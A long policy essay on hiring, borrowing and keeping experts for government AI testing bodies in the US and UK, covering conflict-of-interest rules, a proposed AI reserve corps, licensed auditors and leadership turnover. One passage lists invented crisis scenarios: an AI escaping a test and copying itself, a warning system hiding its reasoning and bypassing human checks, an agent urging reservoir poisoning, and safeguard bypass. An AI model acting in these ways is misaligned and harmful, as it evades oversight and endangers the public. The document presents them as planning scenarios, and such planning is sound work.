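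Lighter rules apply to "special government employees", who serve for no more than 130 days in any 365. They can keep drawing a salary from an outside employer, accept early vesting, and earn money from teaching and writing with fewer restrictions. This status would help our researcher with pay much more than with testing, because the criminal bar on matters that affect her finances would still apply, and if she stayed on her company's payroll, its interests would count as her own. The status better suits a university biologist who owns no AI shares.

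Contractors' staff are mostly exempt from these personal rules, although agencies must check that the contractor doesn't gain an unfair advantage over its competitors. An agency could therefore face fewer legal obstacles to using a company's employee under a contract than to hiring the same person directly, which seems the wrong way round.

British and EU rules depend more on managers' judgement. British civil servants declare relevant interests, and their department decides whether they must sell them or step aside from related work. Some also need approval for jobs they take soon after leaving. EU officials must report interests that could impair their independence, and for two years after leaving they must tell their institution about new jobs, which it can restrict. The European Commission tells applicants to the AI Office that conflict-of-interest rules will apply, but doesn't explain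 them in its call for applications.

### Should governments hire from the companies they test?

Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and those researchers see new models before anyone else. They know how companies run their internal tests, which safeguards tend to be rushed, and what a normal training log looks like. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from repeating trade secrets, but they will still know which questions to ask. An evaluator who has never worked at one of these companies could fail to notice an evasive answer.

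Critics worry that testers hired from AI companies will go easy on former colleagues, or on a company that might hire them next. The second worry is harder to address, because company pay gives even testers who have never worked in industry a reason not to annoy a future employer. A ban on hiring former company staff would not remove that incentive.

Companies have motives for lending or losing staff to government. The Institute for Law & AI lists better access and contacts, and limiting the damage to their reputation if their own model caused the crisis. A company might also share less with the government if a competitor's former engineers test its unreleased model, because it may worry about its secrets. A hire who quit a company over safety may judge that company too harshly.

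Each of the usual safeguards deals with only part of the problem. Staff who sell their shares in a company no longer have a financial stake in it, but they may still have friends there. Recusal keeps testers away from a past employer's models, but they can't recuse themselves from every company that might later offer them a job. The limits on work after leaving government restrict lobbying but do little about the hope of a higher salary.

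There seems to be no published evidence on whether these safeguards have prevented biased AI evaluations. The Institute recommends information barriers and waivers mainly to make it easier to bring in experts. UK AISI's vice-chair came from OpenAI, but its testers have still found flaws in OpenAI's models, and the company has publicly credited them. This is mildly reassuring, though it can't show whether the testers missed other flaws or softened other findings.

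Unlike most regulators, testing bodies can guard against conflicts of interest by having someone else repeat the work. A second tester with no ties to the company could rerun a sample of the tests and mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the first tester's marks were more favourable to the company, managers would have something specific to investigate. This would take some of a small team's time, but the team would lose much more by excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier company.

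Rerunning tests doesn't help as much when a leader has a conflict of interest, because leaders decide which models to test and how to present the results to ministers. An engineer can stop working on one company's models without much disruption, but if the head of a testing centre has to do the same, the centre loses its most senior person whenever that company is in trouble. It therefore makes sense to require leaders to sell their shares in AI companies before they start.

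## Borrowing outside experts, in normal times and in a crisis

Many good experts will not take a government job on such terms. A professor may not want to leave her doctoral students for two years, and an engineer may refuse to sell his shares for a six-month job. Governments can borrow these people instead, or pay the organisations that employ them. A small testing team has little choice but to use outside help. In December 2025 the US centre, then called CAISI, had slightly more than 20 staff and 17 assignments under President Trump's AI Action Plan. That month it invited outsiders to register for guest researcher posts and non-profit collaborations as well as federal jobs.

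### Ways to use people a government does not employ

Besides taking staff on secondment, a government can run a fellowship, which brings people in for a fixed term. Most fellows then leave for jobs elsewhere. Guest researchers work in a government laboratory while their university or company still employs them. Governments also send some work to state-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and to the US Energy Department's national laboratories, which do similar work on a larger scale. They can also buy services from contractors, give grants to researchers who stay where they are, and partner with specialist organisations to build or run tests.

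| Arrangement | Time before work starts | Who usually pays | Independence from AI companies | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Three to six months in the US | Either employer, or both | Weak for company staff, better for academics | Methods and contacts, if permanent staff worked alongside |
| Fellowship | Months | The government, sometimes a foundation | Depends on the fellow's next job | The same, until colleagues forget |
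| Guest researcher | Weeks to months | The home institution | Depends on the home institution | Papers and software |
| Contractor | Weeks under a standing contract, up to two years for a new one | The government | Depends on the firm's other clients | The finished product, but little know-how |
| State-funded centre or national laboratory | Weeks, if an agreement exists | The government | Usually strong | A lot, but at the centre and not in the ministry |
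| Research grant | Months to award, years to finish | The government, often with partners | Strong if researchers can publish freely | Published results and possible recruits |
| Agreement with an evaluator | Months to agree, then days or weeks per test | Often each side covers its own costs | Depends on who else pays the evaluator | Tests and results, if the agreement says so |

The contract times and the American secondment time come from the Institute for Law & AI. The other entries are rough judgements.

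A secondment can cost the government nothing, because American rules allow the home institution to keep paying the whole salary. A foundation can reimburse the institution, but it then gains some say over which posts the government can fill. The home institution can also end the secondment at any time. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that academics can struggle to get leave for a secondment even in ordinary times, with plenty of notice. Staff exchanges between governments avoid commercial ties. The AI Security Institute's 2024 agreement with its American counterpart allowed for transfers of expert staff, though a visitor could probably do only unclassified work.

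The best-known American fellowship, the Tech Force, has little to do with catastrophic risk. In Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*, Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief, said it was meant to modernise the government. Its engineers would work inside departments such as the Treasury and Health, with help from companies including Microsoft and Palantir. It won't supply model evaluators unless an agency such as NIST asks for them.

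The programme is small even as a modernisation effort. According to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026), the government has lost a net total of about 16,700 technology staff under Trump, so a full Tech Force of 1,000 would replace about 6% of them. The Pentagon is preparing its own version, tentatively named "War Force". Kupor said he wanted talent to stay in government long term but expected many members to take private-sector jobs afterwards. An agency will keep what those members learned only if its permanent staff work beside them.

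DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI published in October 2026, came out of a joint research agreement with the US centre. They announced the agreement in February 2025, FedScoop reports, so their first benchmark took about 20 months. The government chose chemistry, experts compiled the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Federal laboratories can contribute staff and equipment to such agreements but can't pay the partner, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. The company sells testing services, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said it could do the same in any field officials cared about.

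Meta, whose models the centre might test, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. That is a good reason for a government chemist to check a sample of the questions, though it is not evidence against them. The centre should also keep its own copy of the questions and marking rules in case the partnership ends. Fenkell himself said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

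Grants suit problems that a testing team has no time to solve. The AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay outside researchers to study how to keep advanced AI under control. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if the first 60 received all of it, though some of the money is presumably for later rounds. The original backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Their money lets the institute fund more work, but it also means that companies help pay for research on their own products. The institute has also made smaller grants, of up to £200,000, for research on the wider effects of AI on society, and has offered bounties for new evaluations. These programmes add to the number of people it could later hire, but grants are too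 slow for questions that ministers need answered within days.

State-funded centres are probably the best source of help with secret work. Many of their staff are citizens who already have clearance, and the centres have standing agreements with agencies. One person interviewed by the Institute for Law & AI thought the national laboratories had more AI expertise than most people realise. The laboratories also run one of the world's fastest supercomputers. But they have used OpenAI's models through a partnership with the company, so they too have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

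Contractors can start quickly only if a standing contract is already in place, in which case officials can usually place an order within weeks. The largest existing standing contracts mostly cover ordinary IT, so the Institute for Law & AI wants new ones written for AI emergencies. A contractor normally hands over a report or a piece of software, and then its staff move on to the next client, taking with them their knowledge of why earlier versions failed.

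### Why permanent staff cannot cover every crisis

In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI study that contains the talent typology, O’Brien, Williams and colleagues make the fullest case for preparing to borrow people in an emergency. Surge capacity is the ability to bring outside experts into government within days or weeks of a crisis.

The study first argues that a government might want hundreds of specialists during a crisis but could not afford to keep them on the payroll between crises. Paying 300 specialists the usual federal maximum of $197,200 would cost about $59 million a year in salary alone, nearly six times the US centre's regular budget, and many would refuse to work for that salary. The study also argues that nobody can predict which specialists a crisis will require, so a flexible pool is better than a fixed set of posts.

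They also argue that people working at the frontier, most of whom are outside government, have the most current knowledge. This is convincing in the case of an official who manages AI contracts in an ordinary department, but less so for a tester who handles several unreleased models a year from competing companies. That tester may know more about how models fail than many company researchers do.

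The study illustrates the need with seven invented crises, which the authors consider plausible within two to five years:

- A company's public model works out secret gaps in American satellite coverage from unclassified sources.
- A military warning system raises threat levels without the required human checks and hides its reasoning.
- A foreign state activates a hidden flaw in AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as the power grid.
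- An AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and copies itself across networks in several countries.
- Hackers steal a model that can help to design biological agents and put it online.
- An attacker gets past a commercial model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic compound and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

The list began with ideas from specialists, was narrowed to those where federal AI experts could make a real difference, and was revised after expert review. It gives no probabilities, so it can't show how large a reserve should be. The espionage agent probably looks less far-fetched now than it did then. By September 2026, Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026) was referring to a growing number of reports of models breaking out and hacking companies.

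The paper used interviews and public sources to map where the experts work, and found the largest concentration in private companies. Universities have deep knowledge in narrow fields, and their students and postdocs rarely own company shares, but most academics have little experience of emergencies. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR have a small number of useful specialists. Inside government, the paper found capable but overstretched teams at the US centre, the national laboratories and several defence and intelligence agencies.

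The Institute for Law & AI calls this map a best guess. Companies are reluctant to say which experts they have, researchers change jobs often, and the government has no full list of its own AI specialists with security clearances. The study covers only American citizens and only the response to a crisis, so it is little help in identifying the people a government needs to prevent one.

It makes six proposals:

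1. Each agency should list the AI security experts it already employs, along with their clearances and second fields.
2. The government should set up a National AI Reserve Corps.
3. Agencies should sign contracts before a crisis that let them call on a firm's experts at short notice.
4. Congress or the personnel office should create a hiring route for AI emergencies, or Congress should open the existing secondment scheme to company staff.
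5. Agencies should speed up clearances and apply consistent rules on past drug use.
6. Congress should pay for recruiters who understand the field.

Governments could make the lists and some of the contract changes within months, without new laws. The lists are the obvious place to start, because without them an agency could spend a week looking outside for someone who already works there.

### The National AI Reserve Corps

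Members of the reserve would complete hiring, vetting and basic training in advance, then return to their usual jobs. A programme office in one agency would recruit them by skill, check them for conflicts of interest and run exercises. If a power grid operator suspected a hidden flaw in its AI, for example, the office would identify members who could find such flaws and call those members up for a few days or weeks. If several agencies wanted the same people, the office would decide who got them.

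Reservists would serve as special government employees, for up to 130 days a year. David Sacks had the same status when he was Trump's AI adviser, and he said in March 2026 that his time was up, Financial Express reports. The limit is awkward for a senior adviser but would hardly affect a reservist who serves for three weeks.

During a call-up, the government would pay ordinary federal rates unless Congress allowed more. Employers could make up the difference in salary and let members' shares keep vesting. Members would also have job protection like that of military reservists, whose employers must generally take them back after service.

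All this would be cheap by the standards of defence spending. Suppose the reserve has 300 members, each paid about $760 a day, which is the federal pay ceiling divided by the number of working days in a year. Six days of exercises for each member would cost about $1.4 million a year, and calling up 100 members for 30 working days would cost another $2.3 million. Top Secret clearances start at just above $5,000 each, so clearing everyone would initially cost at least $1.5 million. The programme office and running the exercises would add to this, but the total should still be far below the cost of 300 permanent posts.

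Former officials told the Institute for Law & AI that civilian reserves are prone to confusion about who is in charge. Its study therefore suggests joint exercises with the agencies, perhaps twice a year and close to the big AI conferences that many members already attend. The study also compares four options for where to place the programme office.

| Home | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
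| White House | Prestige, and experience of similar schemes | Few staff to run operations, and priorities that change with the president |
| Energy Department | Many scientists, and long experience with universities and industry | Emergency response is not its main job |
| Department of Homeland Security | Legal responsibility for emergencies, and experience of surge staffing | Other priorities, and a poor reputation with some AI researchers |
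| NIST | Home of the testing centre, which knows the field | Little spare capacity or experience of crises |

Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join the programme if Homeland Security ran it, which is a serious drawback for one that relies on volunteers. The Energy Department looks like the best choice to run it, provided the testing centre helps choose the members. Congress could give the office its own money and more freedom on pay. The personnel office could act faster than Congress but has little power over pay.

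### Would the members turn up?

An AI company needs its security experts most during an AI crisis. Suppose a reserve has 100 members: 25 work for the company whose model caused the crisis, 45 work for other developers and 30 work elsewhere. Conflict-of-interest rules would probably exclude the first 25. The other developers would be checking their own models for the same fault, so they might release only half of their people. About 53 members would remain, and the share who work at AI companies would fall from 70% to 43%. The reserve would lose many of the people with recent frontier experience, who were the main reason for having it.

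Even if job protection stopped a company from dismissing someone who serves, a manager could still ask them to stay at work for another week. The study relies mainly on incentives, such as free clearances, useful contacts and perhaps tax breaks for employers. These may get people to sign up, but they would probably have little influence when a crisis comes.

In this example, the 25 members with a conflict of interest know the faulty model best, but they would be investigating their own employer. An engineer from a rival company would be a problem too, because the rival might gain from a damning report or from seeing the investigated company's secrets.

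A workable rule would be to let the developer's engineers explain the system openly as company representatives, while reservists from universities, non-profits and state-funded centres judge what they say. Reservists from other companies could work on shared problems, such as writing software to detect copies of a runaway agent.

The National Disaster Medical System is a close existing model. Its members are doctors, nurses and other health workers who become temporary federal employees when the US health department calls them up, with similar job protection. In 2017 the hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck within a month. The system's teams went out and treated patients, but Congress's auditors reported in 2020 that it had been short of responders, and that the department had relied on the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs to help provide care. If an AI reserve were too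 small for overlapping emergencies, it could not fall back on a second large government workforce with the same skills.

Michigan could at first deploy its Cyber Civilian Corps, a group of volunteer security specialists that dates from 2013, only after the governor declared a state of emergency. No cyber-attack met that standard in the early years, and lawmakers relaxed the rule in 2017. An AI reserve would also need a low threshold for deployment, since the AI incidents of 2026 were serious enough to need experts but mostly fell well short of a national emergency.

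Finding applicants may be easier than keeping the programme running. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 hiring drive for its AI Corps drew more than 14,000 applications for 50 posts, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. The team has reportedly since disbanded. It mostly helped the department use AI and was not a reserve, but a reserve that nobody had called on for three years would be at least as easy to cut.

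The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the reserve might be the only one of its proposals that could be enough on its own. That seems optimistic, because permanent staff would still have to notice the crisis, decide which skills it needs and judge what the reservists report. The idea is still worth trying on a small scale. Fifty members who have practised together, most of them from outside the AI companies, would probably be more useful than a list of 300 names.

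### In-house evaluators or licensed auditors

Some people think that governments need few evaluators of their own, even in normal times, and should instead license private auditors and require AI companies to hire them. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, but it did not pass that year. Signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, but the accord does not require those auditors to be licensed.

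Private auditors can pay market salaries, expand as companies release more models, and keep working through a government hiring freeze. They can also specialise, and a regulator could compare their methods. Supporters point out that accountants and product-testing laboratories already do this kind of work for other industries. Opponents reply that an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it, and that the company can switch to a more lenient firm. Auditors may also lack the clearance to see intelligence about attackers, and would recruit from the same small pool of experts that governments struggle to hire from.

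A field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, gives good evidence on the fees. Factories there normally chose and paid the private firms that checked their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else re-measure a sample of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Both groups of auditors were private, so how a regulator chooses, pays and checks auditors may matter more than whether they are civil servants.

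Governments should copy those rules if they license AI auditors, though AI is harder to check. A second inspector can verify a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but a model's score also depends on the tester's computing power and prompts. When two auditors' scores differ, the regulator needs enough skill to tell whether the cause is a legitimate difference in method or careless testing.

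American contracting policy already recognises this. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, an agency that gives contractors critical work must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the results and come up with alternatives, and officials must keep the final say. The policy covers contractors and not auditors whom companies hire, but a government that supervised such auditors would need the same ability. In practice, its staff would have to know:

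- which tests to require, and when a test has become too easy or too familiar to be useful
- whether the auditor had the right version of the model, enough time and computing power, and access with the safeguards off
- how to repeat some of the tests and explain any difference
- what the result means in light of secret intelligence that the auditor has not seen
- what the government can do about it, and how soon

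Checking other people's tests takes fewer staff than doing all the testing. If full testing of 20 releases a year needs about 22 evaluators, repeating one test in five would need four or five. But that few could not cover safeguards and all four risk areas (biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control) without gaps. Two people for each risk area would make eight, about a third of the full team. They would need to be very good, and they should run some tests from scratch each year, or they would gradually lose the ability to judge other people's tests.

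A licensing system would therefore help a body like the US centre more than UK AISI, which already has enough staff to do much of its own testing. It would help least in an emergency. If an approved model caused serious harm, the auditor that approved it would have to investigate its own decision, so the government would still need investigators who had played no part in the approval.

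## Leadership changes, political control and keeping staff

People who can investigate a failed model or check an auditor's work take years to train, so a government has to keep its experts as well as hire them. None of the three main employers publishes a turnover rate, so the rates here are illustrative. If 10% of a team leaves each year, about 73% of the original members remain after three years. At 20% a year, about 51% remain, and at 40%, about 22%. A team of 100 that loses 40 people a year also has to make 40 appointments a year to stay the same size, and experienced staff have to interview and train the recruits.

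Staff are more likely to stay if their team has a long-serving leader, who can protect research that takes two years to produce results, and a legal basis, which makes the team harder for the next government to close. Researchers also want interesting problems, a decent chance of a better job later, and the freedom to publish, because future employers will judge them partly on their public work. The US centre has never had its own legal basis, and since 2025 it has also lost its stable leadership and its freedom to publish.

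### Three heads in four months

Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, resigned in 2025 after President Trump's inauguration. She had also chaired the international network of AI safety institutes. The network picked the head of the British institute to replace her that July, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Her resignation therefore probably also reduced US influence abroad.

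In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the centre's name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that national security had been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre's daily work changed less than its name. Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the centre permanent, told a hearing in January 2026 that both versions had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

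In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he was out four days later. The White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post story that MeriTalk cites. Mitchell reports that, by the Commerce Department's account, Burns was still going through onboarding when it selected someone else, and an official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

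The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Burns's appointment also raised a legitimate concern, because the director of a testing centre decides how to treat his former employer's models and those of its rivals. But his employment history was publicly known, and officials could have dealt with any conflict before appointing him by requiring him to sell his shares or recuse himself. If the Post's account is right, they either failed to check or changed their minds for political reasons.

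Dropping a director so quickly also deters researchers who had no part in the dispute from joining government. Researchers who leave a company for government already give up a lot of money, and few will want to do that for a job that might end within a week because of where they used to work.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and MeriTalk's report gives no reason. He left a few weeks after the dispute over Fable 5, in which political officials had taken the lead, but there seems to be no public evidence linking the two. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader in November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, whose work ranges from atomic clocks to building safety, so he probably has less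 time than a full-time director to argue for new posts or defend an unwelcome finding.

### The halt to public reports

The US centre became less open during the same months. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why, but the administration does not appear to have given a public reason.

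The centre may have had good reasons to withhold its reports. The executive order of 2 June called for a classified test of cyber capability, and officials may have worried that public reports would help foreign states work out what the test contains. A detailed assessment can also show attackers where a model is weak. But the centre could have left out the sensitive parts, as the British institute does, and published the rest. The halt also does not seem to cover the centre's partners, since Scale AI published results in October from a chemistry benchmark it developed jointly with the centre.

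The halt makes it harder for outsiders to correct the centre's mistakes and for Congress to tell whether the administration follows its testers' advice. It probably hurts retention too. An evaluator who spends two years on work that nobody outside government can read will have little to show a university or a future employer. People in intelligence agencies accept this, but they know about it when they join. The Associated Press mentions departures from the US centre but not how many people left or why, so the effect of the halt on staff is still a guess.

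### A closer tie to the White House

By 30 September 2026 the centre had become CAISSI, a name that includes "Super Intelligence". NIST edited its careers page that day, using "SI" where one would expect "AI". It also edited its general page about the technology, now called *Super intelligence* (2017). Trump had signed the voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September.

The centre officially reports to the director of NIST. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office as well. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the article does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it cited the new Super Intelligence Force and the study of AI risks that Trump had commissioned, and promised that American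 leadership would continue for the public's benefit.

Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House has altered a result, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out if it had, because publication has been halted.

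Supporters of the arrangement reasonably argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The centre tested Anthropic's model in June but apparently had little influence on the decision to restrict it, and direct access to the White House might have given it more.

Britain made a similar move more openly. In July 2026 the government put its AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office because, as Computer Weekly reported, it thought AI needed a government-wide strategy led from the centre. The change was public, Parliament knows which minister to question, and the institute has continued to publish. The American arrangement would worry people less if it had those features.

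Being close to the centre of government does not guarantee influence either. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, called the break-up of the science department a mistake and pointed out that the Government Digital Service had struggled to bring about digital change from the Cabinet Office.

In mid-November NIST still listed no vacancies in any of the US centre's six teams, though researchers could apply to the Applied Systems team through a National Academies associateship programme, which has rounds in February and August. An empty careers page is weak evidence that a centre is in decline unless it stays empty for a long time. AISI also had no technical vacancies in late November, only weeks after the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

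### Turnover at the British institute

The British institute has also lost a lot of senior people.

| Post | Who left | When and why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Oliver Ilott | August 2025, promoted within the science department | Adam Beaumont became interim director |
| Interim director | Adam Beaumont | August 2026, to return to the intelligence agency GCHQ | Henry de Zoete became director |
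| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | End of September 2026, personal circumstances | She became part-time vice-chair |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | 2026, family reasons | He stayed on as an adviser |
| Strategy principal | Brigit Goebelbecker | October 2026, to run a non-profit | No successor announced with her new job |

Ilott's dates come from his official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, and Beaumont's and de Zoete's come from UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). A June copy of AISI's *About* page still listed Irving as chief scientist. The institute therefore changed its director, chief technology officer and chief scientist within about five months.

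Leung also gave up her job as the prime minister's AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she took over the role in August 2025 from Matt Clifford, who left for personal reasons. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office said only that it would appoint a new adviser in due course. The direct link between the testers and the prime minister depended on Leung holding both jobs, so it weakened when she left them.

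So many changes would worry any research organisation, but the circumstances were much better than in Washington. Leung and Irving kept roles at the institute, so their colleagues can still ask them why a test works as it does. Beaumont led the institute for almost a year despite the "interim" in his title, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his intelligence background would strengthen its ties with the security services. De Zoete had helped to set up the institute. There is no public sign that ministers forced anyone out. But the damage from losing research leaders can take a year or more to appear, so it is too early to say that the handover worked.

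De Zoete's appointment contrasts with the treatment of Burns. He worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove, was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign and later advised Rishi Sunak on AI. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that a Labour government nevertheless brought him back into the science department in March 2026. The government made him the institute's director five months later, which suggests Labour valued his experience more than party loyalty.

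He has also said he has invested in more than a hundred start-ups. The institute should publish which AI holdings he has kept, if any.

### Where people go and why they stay

Of the five people in the table, Ilott and Beaumont moved to other government jobs, Irving and Goebelbecker chose non-profits, and Leung stayed on part-time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) announced Goebelbecker as its new head, and Irving is starting an alignment research organisation near San Francisco. Peter Wallich, a former senior risk adviser, moved to the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. None of these people joined a frontier AI company. But they are a handful of mostly senior staff, and an engineer's move to a much better-paid job at a company like OpenAI is unlikely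 to be publicly announced.

Some of these moves are good for the government. A tester who leaves for a non-profit can still build evaluations that the institute uses, and might come back. The government loses more when someone takes unwritten knowledge to a company that the institute tests.

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* is the most detailed public account of what keeps a senior researcher in government. He had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and expected that joining government would mean giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He later called that expectation "a bad take". Some research needs a company's computers and full access to its newest model, but he found that company teams tend to pursue a narrow set of approaches, which leaves many others for outside researchers to try.

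His job also became broader. At first, about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases, but by the end, 80% of it was spread across most of the institute's research teams. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He says bureaucratic friction fell over time, because a team that gets results with unusual freedoms tends to be given more.

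Irving was also trying to recruit his successor, so he had a reason to emphasise the good parts of the job. His account is still useful because it describes specific work, and because he left despite the interesting research and access to ministers when his family had reasons to move. Some turnover will happen however well a government runs its team, so it should plan for people to leave.

Governments can prevent some departures, and offering a career path helps. Nate Burnikell was head of safety at the taskforce that became the institute, then ran its research unit as deputy director, and is now chief strategy officer, according to his official profile, *Nate Burnikell*. That path is attractive for a civil servant, but the prospects for a research engineer on a 24-month appointment are less clear. The institute offers five days a year for training, money for conferences and opportunities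 to publish, but many engineers would probably value a permanent contract more.

### The Homeland Security AI Corps

The US Department of Homeland Security set out to hire 50 AI specialists for its AI Corps in 2024 and announced the first ten that June. The corps attracted applicants easily, but it has reportedly disbanded. No public record seems to show how many people left, when, or whether they resigned or lost their jobs.

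The Corps was vulnerable to a change of leadership, as any new team could be. It began as one homeland security secretary's initiative, so a successor could end it without asking Congress. Its staff were also new, and federal employees have much weaker protection against dismissal in their first year, or their first two years in many posts outside the competitive service. In February 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to dismiss large numbers of people still on probation. Anyone who joined the Corps in the second half of 2024 would still have been on probation then. It is unclear how many members the department dismissed, but a government that recruits quickly just before an election should expect this risk.

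*AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise immediately. Candidates who remember the Corps may hesitate to take government jobs.

### Writing the US centre into law

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the US centre a basis in law. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also double the centre's regular budget and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Supporters hope a more secure centre could recruit more easily.

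The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said he might combine it with related bills for a vote in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then has to start again.

Combining the bills could help the centre's bill pass as part of a larger package, but it could also lead to the bill's defeat. The bills come from the Great American AI Act, a draft that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Transformer reported that most Democrats found this provision too broad. The science committee unanimously supported the centre itself, so the centre's bill might do better alone.

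A law making the centre permanent would protect only what Congress wrote into it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports making the centre permanent but told the January hearing that it should focus on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. If the law required the centre to write standards but only vaguely permitted it to test models, the centre could lose its testers without breaking the law. H.R. 9363 also might not have saved Burns's job or ensured that the reports continued. Congress would need to add specific rules about the director and publication to do that.

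Britain has no such law, but its institute has so far survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister because each government wanted it. The lack of a law also let Burnham move the institute to another ministry with a single announcement, and a less supportive prime minister could close it almost as easily.

### Moving it out of NIST

Some American lawmakers want to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department, or to the Energy, State or War departments. Transformer explains that Commerce's job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with reporting that a popular product is dangerous. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The War Department has expertise in weapons, but it also buys AI models and has had a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so it looks like the worst place for a neutral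 tester.

If the centre remains mainly a testing team, Congress would do better to leave it in NIST and protect its work. NIST has a long reputation for careful measurement and little reason to favour any developer. A move could take up a year of managers' time on computer accounts, pay systems and security approvals, while developers keep releasing models. The Great American AI Act draft would take the centre out of NIST but keep it inside Commerce, where it would license private organisations to audit AI companies. Moving it for that purpose makes more sense, because a licensing body needs legal powers that NIST does not usually have.

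### Fixed terms and protected publication

A fixed term of perhaps five years would let a director serve across a presidential election and plan research lasting more than a few months. It would give little protection against a determined president. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, on the day the bureau published weak employment figures. Congress also has limited power to restrict dismissals. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that protected the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal, although that agency had much greater powers than a testing centre.

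Congress could instead require the president to explain a dismissal in writing. This is a weak protection, because a president may ignore the rule or give a bland reason, but it would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to be so vague about Burns. A named deputy from the permanent staff would help more right after a dismissal, since someone who knows the work could take over.

Protected publication would probably do more good than a fixed term. American statistical agencies announce in advance when they will release important economic figures, which makes it obvious if officials hold back a bad month. A testing centre could follow a similar rule:

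- Publish a short assessment within 60 days of a model's public release.
- Let the centre's director decide what the assessment concludes.
- Let security officials remove details that would help an attacker, but not the overall finding.
- Send the full version to the relevant committees of Congress, with a written reason for anything left out or late.

The main objection is that American developers share their models voluntarily, and may share less or stop if they expect every embarrassing result to become public. The centre could reduce this risk by showing developers the draft and giving them time to fix a flaw. Britain's institute also relies on voluntary access and has published a great deal, so companies seem willing to tolerate some bad publicity. The 60 days are only a suggestion. The administration could adopt a rule like this without waiting for Congress.

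### Independence and democratic control

Political decisions about these teams can be legitimate. Voters elect governments to set priorities, and AI researchers have no special right to decide how much risk a country should accept in return for economic growth. Researchers may also share assumptions that most of the public would reject. As an elected government, the Trump administration was entitled to tell the centre in 2025 to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and it did so in public.

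Ministers should also be able to choose a director they trust. A director they dislike may keep the job but lose all access to them, which would leave the centre independent but useless. On this view, the administration had the right to remove Burns, but doing so after he had accepted the job was careless and probably discouraged other candidates.

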